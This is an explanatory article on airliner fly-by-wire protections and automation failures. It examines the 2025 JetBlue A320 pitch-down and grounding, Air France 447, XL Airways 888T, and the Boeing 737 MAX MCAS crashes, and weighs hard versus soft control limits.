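On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces the airline's fault report, which identified ELAC 2 as the cause. JetBlue replaced the computer.

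The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the flight path. Alpha protection would have disconnected the autopilot, so a false stall reading like the one on Lufthansa 1829 is an unlikely explanation. A similar malfunction could in principle affect any aircraft whose computers move the elevators, including one with soft limits. The event therefore illustrates a risk of fly-by-wire, but it is weak evidence on whether pilots should be able to exceed a limit.

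The suspected cause is radiation. A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to flight controls, and told operators that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable.

*Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), argues that a cosmic ray was a more likely cause than solar radiation because no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October. It also reports that Airbus reached its explanation by ruling out alternatives on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. That makes radiation a reasonable suspicion, but finding the corrupted data would be stronger evidence. The article is less reliable on Qantas 72. It states that ATSB thought a particle strike extremely unlikely, but ATSB had left the possibility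 open.

A software update can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation without any change to its chips. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that airliners do not use radiation-hardened processors, because these are bulky and slow. Several channels do the same calculation instead, and outvote one that has a flipped bit. Software can also keep three copies of critical values and repair the one that differs. Daniels, who helped write the industry's standard for airborne software, suspects that the L104 update added a function without enough of these checks, but says this is a guess.

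FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was meant to protect against loss of control. If the suspicion about the update is right, Airbus also introduced a new way for the aircraft to pitch down.

### Grounding and repair

The emergency order affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the world's A320 family. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to replace or modify the suspect ELACs before the next flight after 29 November. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to move an aircraft to where the work could be done.

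EASA warned that in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its strength. The A320's load limit is meant to stop pilots from doing this, but it is also software and does not necessarily protect against a malfunction in the computers that carry out the commands.

The repair was mostly quick. ch-aviation reported that newer aircraft only had to go back to the earlier software, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by the order might need the change, at three hours of labour each. By 1 December, SIDC counted fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide that still needed the repair.

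In July 2026 EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which still bans L104 but lets airlines install later approved ELACs as well as the earlier version. It also requires changes to the flight manual. An accompanying EASA notice attributes the susceptibility to a software update. The directive is less definite, calling the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

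The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. Its investigators watched Thales examine the ELACs in France and sent other components to their manufacturers for testing.

### Different faults, different remedies

All three aircraft pitched down when no dangerous condition justified it, but no single design change would have dealt with all three cases.

| Change | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | JetBlue 1230 |
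|---|---|---|---|
| Use the middle of three sensor values | Would have discarded the spikes | No help, because the middle value was also false | No help if the fault was inside the computer |
| Replace the hard limit with a soft one | Little help in a two-second event | Pilot could have pulled through the resistance | No help |
| Give the crew a procedure for switching off the faulty unit | Might have prevented the second pitch-down, or both | Would have restored normal handling much sooner | Too slow |

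A soft limit would have made the biggest difference on the Lufthansa flight. A Boeing 777 with the same false data might have given a false stall warning and made the control column heavy to pull, but its pilots could have kept the nose up by pulling harder or switched the protection off. The A321's crew could disable the limit only by cutting off the data it depended on.

If the protection were easier to switch off, a crew could do so when it is right and then stall the aircraft, as the AirAsia 8501 crew did after losing the hard limits. Airbus's procedure for false alpha protection reduces this risk by limiting use of the switches to particular symptoms. If the nose keeps dropping despite full back stick while the airspeed is above the lowest selectable speed, the crew have good reason to distrust the angle-of-attack data. They still need to know that the airspeed is correct, which the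 Lufthansa crew checked.

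## When protection drops out: Air France 447 and XL Airways 888T

A hard limit can also be missing when the pilots need it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, an Airbus A330 lost its stall protection after its speed probes iced up, and the crew stalled it at cruising altitude. On XL Airways flight 888T in 2008, two frozen sensors disabled an A320's protection without warning, and the crew then slowed the plane to test the protection. The two crashes killed 235 people. Critics of hard limits often cite them as evidence that pilots come to depend on the protection and don't know what to do without it.

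### Iced probes at 35,000 feet

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain went to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC and left two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and his colleague had 4,479.

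Airliners measure speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the pressure of the oncoming air. Electric heaters keep the tubes clear, but in some high clouds ice crystals can fill a tube faster than the heater can melt them. In an example from BEA, a blockage makes an A330's indicated speed fall from 272 knots to 97 and its altimeter read about 300 feet too low. Such blockages usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

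The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed measurements. They reject one that differs too much from the others, and if the remaining two then disagree, they reject those as well. They also stop using the speed if it drops by more than 30 knots in a second. At 2:10:05 the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers changed to a version of alternate law with no limit on angle of attack. The angle-of-attack sensors were still working. The computers presumably dropped the limit because the stalling angle depends on Mach number, and they no longer had a reliable value for it.

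| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, and the pilot flying pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | Other copilot announces the loss of the speeds, then alternate law |
| 2:10:36 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, with the aircraft climbing through about 37,000 feet |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:06 | Right speed display recovers at 185 knots, with the aircraft near its peak of 38,000 feet |
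| About 2:11:42 | Captain returns, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | Aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft would have stayed roughly level if the pilot had left its pitch alone, because a centred sidestick still commanded 1 g. He would soon have needed more thrust, since the engines were set slightly too low for level flight. But every speed display was correct again within about a minute.

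Instead, within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the climb reached 7,000 feet per minute. An aircraft can climb that fast at this height only by giving up speed. Without drag or added energy, the speed after climbing a height h would be

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh.

An A330 at Mach 0.8 moves through the air at about 460 knots, so a 3,000-foot climb would slow it to about 380. The airspeed display reads lower in thinner air, so it would show a drop from about 275 knots to 210. Drag presumably accounts for most of the further drop to 185.

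In cruise at Mach 0.8, the aircraft's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning in alternate law. When the continuous warning began, the pilot flying selected full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. Over the next minute, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

### Why nobody acted on the warning

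The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA offered several possible reasons. An alert for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds and may have drowned it out. The flight directors' steering cues had disappeared and then reappeared with an instruction to climb. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression of high speed, pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

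BEA also thought he might have dismissed the warning as false because he shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. This finding matters most for hard limits, but it is conjecture, since he never said what he believed. The other copilot had read out the change to alternate law 35 seconds before the continuous warning began.

The change was not easy to understand from the display. When alternate law took effect, the crew saw a message that protections were lost, although the load limit was still active and some versions of alternate law also keep reduced speed protection. The only indication of which version they had was a small red flag beside the speed scale.

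### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false alarms, Airbus designed the system to treat the vanes' readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which also silenced the stall warning.

With an angle of attack of around 40 degrees, air no longer entered Flight 447's pitot probes from the front, and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The stall warning then stopped, just after the captain came back into the cockpit. The aircraft was always flying faster than 60 knots. In its last second, it was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at about 108, or roughly 150 knots along its path.

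When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, and the stall warning came back. When he mistakenly raised the nose again, the warning stopped. BEA found that on at least two occasions he seemed to respond to the returning warning by pulling the nose up.

By then the aircraft was probably beyond saving. Its angle of attack never again fell below 35 degrees, and BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered. The 60-knot rule may have done more harm earlier. The stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and BEA calculated that it should have lasted several seconds. It stopped early because some of the iced probes were already reading less than 60 knots. A longer warning at that point, with the aircraft still near 35,000 feet and flying normally, would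 have been harder to dismiss.

FlightGlobal reported that the French pilots' union SNPL threatened to stop helping the investigation until it was sure BEA was not scapegoating the crew. In its final report, BEA asked European regulators to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

### What the uncoupled sidesticks hid

An Airbus's two sidesticks are not linked, so moving one does not move the other. The copilot in the left seat could not feel his colleague pulling and had to work out what was happening from the instruments. He noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, which was not enough to stop the climb, and the left-seat copilot went back to reading failure messages.

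At 2:11:37 the other copilot took control using the priority function, which lets one pilot disable the other's stick. The pilot flying took control back almost immediately, and neither announced what he was doing. The recorder shows that about two minutes later both were moving their sticks at the same time.

Linked controls might have shown the other copilot, and later the captain, that somebody was still holding the nose up. BEA did not list the unlinked sidesticks among the causes and contributing factors, though many commentators treat them as a main cause of the crash. They may not have been decisive. When it mattered most, the other copilot already knew the aircraft was climbing. On Asiana 214, the columns were linked and there were three pilots in the cockpit, yet nobody acted on the pilot's growing pull. The unlinked sidesticks probably hid more after the stall, when the captain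 was trying to work out why the aircraft was descending fast with the nose 15 degrees up and the engines, at first, near full power.

### XL Airways 888T: a test of protection that wasn't there

XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 it had leased from Air New Zealand. BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes the flight from Perpignan on 27 November 2008 as a check of the aircraft's systems before the handover. Two XL pilots were flying, an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them, and four other people were on board.

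Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without first covering the gaps around its angle-of-attack sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it. According to Albright (2016), a pilot who reproduces long extracts from the French report, water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze in the cruise at 32,000 feet, locking them at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were plausible for cruise and they agreed with each other, so the computers accepted them, as later happened on Lufthansa 1829. The readings were far too low to set off the protection in a real stall, whereas those on the Lufthansa flight set it off when nothing was wrong.

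The limit speeds on the pilots' displays were false as well. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and lift depends on the square of the speed and on a lift coefficient C that rises with angle of attack α. The speed at which the aircraft will reach a limiting angle is therefore

V(limit) = V × √[C(α) / C(α limit)].

With α frozen, the square root is a constant for a given flap setting. If it were 0.6 (an invented figure), the display would show a limit of 90 knots at an airspeed of 150 knots, and 60 knots at 100 knots. However slowly the crew flew, their margin above the limit would appear to be the same proportion of their airspeed.

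The crew had one clue, a message to check the aircraft's weight, but they did not notice it. The message appeared because the weight the aircraft calculated from the angle of attack disagreed with the take-off weight minus the fuel burned.

### The low-speed check

The check involved slowing the aircraft with the flaps and landing gear down until the angle-of-attack protection took over. Flight Safety Foundation notes that under Airbus's manual, a crew performing it must include a qualified test pilot, brief the minimum speeds in advance, and decide how to stop if the system fails. The manual set the check at 14,000 feet, but the crew began it on the approach to Perpignan and levelled off at 3,000 feet. An air traffic controller had refused their earlier request to perform manoeuvres, so they were fitting the checks in where they could.

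The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, the minimum for its weight, at 15:44:58 UTC. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots and with the nose 18.6 degrees up, the one working sensor set off the stall warning. If someone had read out 107 knots beforehand as the speed at which to abandon the check, the crew could have ended it before the stall.

Meanwhile, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position. The protection normally prevents this as the aircraft nears the stall, so the frozen sensors had removed this safeguard as well as the limit itself.

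The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. BEA found that pilots learned this technique for an approaching stall. The aircraft rolled violently from side to side, and the measured airspeeds diverged so much that the computers treated all three air data units as failed. Ten seconds after the stall warning began, the computers changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The stabiliser stayed at full nose-up, and the pilots received a message to trim by hand.

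Nobody touched the trim wheel. The captain briefly got the speed back to 138 knots with the stick fully forward. But the engines, which hang below the wings and were at full power, pushed the nose up, and the stabiliser pushed it up harder as the speed rose. The nose reached 57 degrees above the horizon, the speed fell below 40 knots, and the aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning.

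Reducing thrust or turning the trim wheel would have helped, but the crew had very little time to think of either. The aircraft had returned to normal law after the alternate-law check about seven minutes earlier, and was officially still in normal law when it stalled. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists poor coordination among the three pilots and possible fatigue as contributing factors.

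### Did the crews rely on the limits?

The crew of flight 888T plainly relied on the protection. The captain let the speed fall to the stall because he expected the computers to prevent it, and he would hardly have done this at 3,000 feet in an aircraft without the function. However, the flight was a test of equipment, and the crew's mistake was to use the function they were testing as their only protection against its failure. Airline pilots have no reason to do this on an ordinary flight, so the case is weak evidence about how much they rely on the protection in everyday flying.

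The argument is harder to make for flight 447. The pilot's pull would have been survivable in normal law, so he may have acted as though the limit were still there. But other explanations fit equally well. A pilot who fears flying too fast pulls the nose up and cuts the thrust. Full thrust with the nose about 12 degrees up resembles the stall procedure for take-off, which he may have remembered and applied at the wrong height.

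BEA studied earlier events in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and found that pilots often doubted the stall warning or took it for a false alarm. But the aircraft in those known events stayed fairly close to their flight paths, so long, steep pulls on the stick were not common among these crews.

There is better evidence for a kind of reliance that develops slowly, through training and experience. Both copilots had spent their airline careers on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft. They had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, in sessions that emphasized the protections in normal law, and had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. If airlines train less for stalls because the aircraft normally prevents them, pilots will be poorly prepared in the rare cases when it doesn't.

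That gap could also have causes other than hard limits. Autopilots fly nearly all of the cruise on every modern airliner, whatever its control laws. In July 2014 an Air Algérie MD-83, a conventional aircraft with linked control columns and no hard limits, stalled at cruising height in icing conditions over Mali and crashed, killing all 116 people on board. Although the captain of flight 447 had flown older airliners, including the Caravelle and the Boeing 737, he did not recognise the stall either. However, the stall warning was already cutting in and out when he reached the cockpit.

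### The same failed sensors with soft limits

A Boeing 777 with the same iced probes would probably have lost its protection too, since its computers switch to a mode without it when they have no air data. But its pilots would have felt more warning through the controls. On most aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls. The A330 in alternate law gave no such cue, and BEA noted that with too little thrust it could slow to a stall with nobody touching the stick. BEA thought this might have helped hide the approaching stall from the pilot flying. A 777 would also have shaken the column in his hands, which is harder to miss than a spoken warning in a noisy cockpit.

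It is uncertain how much difference that makes. The rising force did not prompt the Asiana pilot to check his speed. A frightened pilot who believes he is flying too fast might interpret a shaking column the same way he interpreted the shaking wing.

The case for soft limits is stronger on flight 888T. The 777's speed cues depend partly on airspeed, which was correct until the stall, so frozen angle-of-attack sensors should not have removed them all. Its computers also do not trim for speeds below a set minimum. In a 777, the crew would have felt the column grow heavy, and the stabiliser would probably not have run to full nose-up. But this advantage comes from using a second kind of measurement and limiting the trim, and Airbus could do both while keeping its hard limit.

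### New probes, training and displays

Airlines and regulators knew about the icing problem before the crash. European regulators had analysed earlier cases and decided not to order airlines to change the probes. Air France had begun replacing its probes with a newer model and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. It finished the rest by 11 June. EASA then banned the older model from A330s and A340s and allowed only one of the newer model on each aircraft, so at least two of the three probes had to come from another manufacturer. It also started work on certification tests that include ice crystals.

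Air France added simulator sessions that summer in which crews flew at high altitude in alternate law, lost their airspeed readings and approached a stall. The BEA wanted regulators to make such exercises compulsory and to include surprise, because pilots who know which failure is coming do not learn how they react to an unexpected one. US rules adopted in 2013 required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and upset recovery by 2019.

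Displays have proved a harder problem. Airbus offers a backup speed scale that uses angle of attack in place of the pitot probes. To use the original version, crews first had to switch off all three air data units, and Airbus advised against using it above 25,000 feet, so it would have been of little use to flight 447 in the first minute. On flight 888T it could have misled the crew, because the angle-of-attack readings were false. Each crew had good data for either airspeed or angle of attack, but not both, which is an argument for showing pilots both measurements. BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator, and Albright finds it strange that an aircraft so dependent on this angle does not show it to its pilots.

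### The criminal case over flight 447

A Paris court tried Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter and acquitted both in April 2023. The judges found some imprudent errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and fined each company the maximum €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Airways reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training.

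BEA does not assign blame. Its report put the pilot's control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall in its chain of events, but traced much of the crew's behaviour to training, confusing displays and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The court was deciding who was legally responsible for those conditions, so its ruling sounds harsher on the companies. Newsday (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

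## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that kept overruling its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had no hard limits, and Boeing's stated principle was that pilots should have final authority. The pilots had one set of switches to reverse any automatic movement of the tail and another to cut it off. Yet in October 2018 and March 2019, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down on two of these aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people. In each case, the software was responding to false readings from a single sensor.

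### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. The pilot controls its pitch with a column that moves the elevators through cables and hydraulics rather than fly-by-wire. The larger horizontal stabiliser sits ahead of the elevators, and an electric motor tilts it to trim the aircraft so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. The pilot can run the motor with switches on the control wheel, or move the stabiliser by hand with a trim wheel beside the seat.

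The 737 MAX has engines with larger fans and reshaped casings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, tests showed that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. On a 777, Boeing could have corrected this in the software between the column and the elevators. The 737 had no such software, but its speed trim system already moved the stabiliser automatically while the pilot flew by hand. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system. MCAS was meant to improve the handling and reduce the tendency to pitch up near the stall, which is a narrower purpose than the term "anti-stall system", used by Euronews (2019) and many others, implies.

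Boeing at first meant MCAS to work only at medium Mach numbers, but in March 2016 extended it to low Mach numbers. The tail's force depends on the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move roughly four times as far to produce the same force. Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. After this change, it had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept its original hazard classification.

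### How the first version worked

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. It worked in this way:

1. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the sensor's reading exceeded a threshold that depended on Mach number, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about 10 seconds.
2. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
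3. If the pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped at once. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again.

With a false high reading, the second step never happened, so the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had put it. Because of the third step, a pilot who trimmed up briefly recovered only a little of the lost trim and set off another full activation.

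Pulling back on the column cut off the motor driving nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. Boeing removed the cut-off for MCAS commands because MCAS had to work as the aircraft approached a stall, when pilots are usually pulling back. This made MCAS very different from the 777's soft limits, because a MAX pilot could pull as hard as possible while the stabiliser kept moving the other way.

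### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off, and his airspeed and altitude displays read too low. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that the faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots.

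Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. The crew corrected that too and then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, though they had no way of knowing that the flaps had this effect. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every activation, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

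A crew can correct nearly everything and still lose ground. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots restore a share *r* of that, then after *n* activations the stabiliser is out of trim by

*n* × 2.5 × (1 − *r*) degrees.

With *r* at 90%, ten activations leave it 2.5 degrees out, the same as one activation with no correction. At one activation every 18 seconds, this would take three minutes.

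A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. After several activations, they noticed that the trim was moving by itself, and the captain disconnected the trim motor with two cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew used the trim wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. KNKT found that the written defect entry was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault before flight 610.

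### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a single false reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

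Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB), traces several other problems to the left sensor. The captain's stick shaker ran almost until the end of the flight. His airspeed display read too low, and the computers calculated a minimum speed that was far too high. The autopilot lowered the nose to reach that speed. The autothrottle left the engines near take-off thrust because it was no longer receiving valid commands, and the crew got no alert about this.

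The table gives the stabiliser's position in trim units, each about one degree. A lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor fails, and the stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt and stays on for 32 seconds | 5.6 to 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
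| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation, which the captain interrupts by trimming up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | Crew set the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third activation, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | First officer tries the trim wheel | No useful change |
| About 05:43:11 | Crew restore electric trim and trim up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
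| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, lasting about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

By the end, the nose was more than 40 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was flying at 500 knots.

### Why the cutout switches and trim wheel failed

The cutout switches stopped the third activation from moving the stabiliser, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. This left the aircraft badly out of trim, because the captain had undone the second activation but almost none of the first.

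He probably needed about 11 more seconds of trimming to return the stabiliser to its position before MCAS first activated. During the nine-second correction, his switches moved it at roughly 0.2 units a second, and it was still 2.3 units below that position. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster, at 0.27 degrees a second, so the switches took about 12 seconds to undo one full activation. Under the runaway trim checklist, as the NTSB summarises it, pilots were to hold the column, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. The summary has no separate step for restoring the trim electrically before cutting off the motor.

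The crew may have cut the correction short. French investigators say the crew moved the switches to cutout during the nine seconds of trimming, while the EAIB says they did so about a second after it ended. The flight recorder logs the pilots' trim commands only while both switches are in the normal position, so its data would look much the same either way.

That left the trim wheel, which the first officer tried for about five seconds before saying it was not working. The aircraft was already flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the air loads on the stabiliser made the wheel very hard to turn. At a fixed setting, those loads grow with the square of the speed, so they were almost 90% higher at 367 knots, near the end of the cutout period, than at 267 knots, when MCAS first activated. Holding the elevators up adds to the load on the stabiliser. Easing the pull on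 the control column would have made the wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop.

The first officer also had to pull on the column, because the nose rose when both men pulled and sank when only one did. Their pull averaged 94 pounds over two and a half minutes. US certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds for longer periods. Even if they had shared the load equally, each would have been pulling nearly five times the long-term limit.

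They nevertheless climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airport. The captain then said the pull was not enough, and the crew switched the motor back on, presumably to regain electric trim. MCAS could not activate while a pilot held the trim switch, so about 10 seconds of continuous trimming might have saved them, but they made only two brief inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time, and they could no longer hold the nose up.

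### Disagreement over the crew's actions

The Ethiopian report's probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle of attack, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In comments that it asked the Ethiopians to append, BEA objected that the contributing factors also concerned only MCAS. It wanted the report to add these points about the crew and airline:

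- The crew did not carry out the stall or unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated.
- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure called for turning it off.
- The crew used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive.
- The airline sent out information about MCAS through a document system that could not show whether pilots had read or understood it.

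The BEA also regretted that the published transcript omitted passages showing the first officer's difficulties. After Ethiopian investigators left the NTSB's comments out of the final report, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022).

The investigators also disagreed about the sensor. BEA reported that the manufacturer's tests and modelling ruled out every explanation except an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical and flight control faults in the weeks before the crash that a bird could not have caused. But an aircraft with earlier faults can still hit a bird, so those faults are weak evidence against an impact. The manufacturer had an interest in the outcome, though BEA accepted its finding.

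BEA's point about thrust is strong, because slowing down would have made both the column and the trim wheel easier to move. Its point about electric trim is less certain. Pilots in simulator sessions told investigators that trimming until the force disappeared felt instinctive, but they were probably expecting the failure. The captain was dealing with a shaking column, a false airspeed reading and warnings that the aircraft was sinking towards the ground. BEA itself thought the stick shaker and warning lights had destabilised the crew.

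The Indonesian investigation of the earlier crash identified a wider range of causes. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that it listed nine contributing factors, including design, training and maintenance, with Boeing's part coming first in the chain.

### Authority on paper and in practice

The crews had formal final authority throughout. They could stop MCAS with a thumb switch or turn it off with the cutout switches, which worked against the third MCAS command on flight 302. The pilots of Lufthansa 1829 had less formal authority because they had no direct switch for Airbus's stall protection. But the Lufthansa captain levelled off by pulling fully back, while the same instinctive response on the MAX had no effect on MCAS.

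To use their authority, the MAX pilots had to recognise a trim fault while other alarms indicated a stall or bad airspeed data. The speed trim system also turns the trim wheel on normal flights, so a moving wheel did not by itself mean a fault. The pilots then had to trim almost fully back, set the cutout switches within the next five seconds, and keep the speed low enough to turn the wheel by hand. Turning it took little strength if they did all this early, but more than two pilots could sustain if they acted late or in the wrong order.

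A switch that turned off only MCAS would have helped, because the captain could have kept using electric trim. The crew would still have had to know that MCAS was the problem.

### The assumption about pilots

Boeing classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Boeing based this classification on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB lists four, all consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

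| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the false command and could counter it with normal control movements | The crew of Lion Air 610 countered more than 20 activations without stopping them for good |
| Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew's pull averaged 94 pounds for two and a half minutes |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force | The Ethiopian captain's first correction undid less than a tenth of the activation |
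| Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised | The crew of Lion Air 610 did not use the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them while badly out of trim |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop, but they did not have to deal with an active stick shaker and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. This made their task much easier than that of the three crews who faced the failure in flight, only one of which landed safely.

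The classification affected the hardware because a single sensor can meet the limit for a "major" failure, which is about one in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. If the sensor failed as often as the "major" category allowed, and two in three crews then lost the aircraft, as in the three known cases, there would be a crash about every 150,000 flight hours, thousands of times more often than the catastrophic limit allows. Three cases are too few to establish the share of crews who would lose the aircraft, but even if it were one in a hundred, the crash rate would be about 100 times the limit.

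When the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019, it also faulted the agency's guidance, which let manufacturers assume a prompt pilot response but did not clearly tell them to consider several alerts at once. The FAA's alerting rules did require that pilots be able to understand simultaneous alerts, but Boeing's trim assessment did not test this for MCAS.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways:

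- It turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- The pilot can always overcome its maximum effect with the control column.

Comparing the two sensors would alone have prevented both crashes, since they disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, so MCAS stays off when they disagree. The pilot then loses some help with handling near the stall, but this is much less dangerous than false nose-down trim.

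The comparison would not catch two sensors that were wrong in the same way, as happened on some Airbus flights. The limit on MCAS's authority would still work, because it does not depend on the sensors. If both give false high readings, MCAS can trim the nose down once, and a pilot can hold it up by pulling back, without first working out what has failed. This makes MCAS more like one of the 777's soft limits. Boeing said the changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air crash "from ever happening again". The design supports that claim for this fault, but the other false warnings from a bad sensor could still distract a crew.

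### Further changes to the MAX family

Congress has required two changes that deal with those warnings. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Computers estimate a synthetic angle of attack from other measurements, which should help identify which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong.

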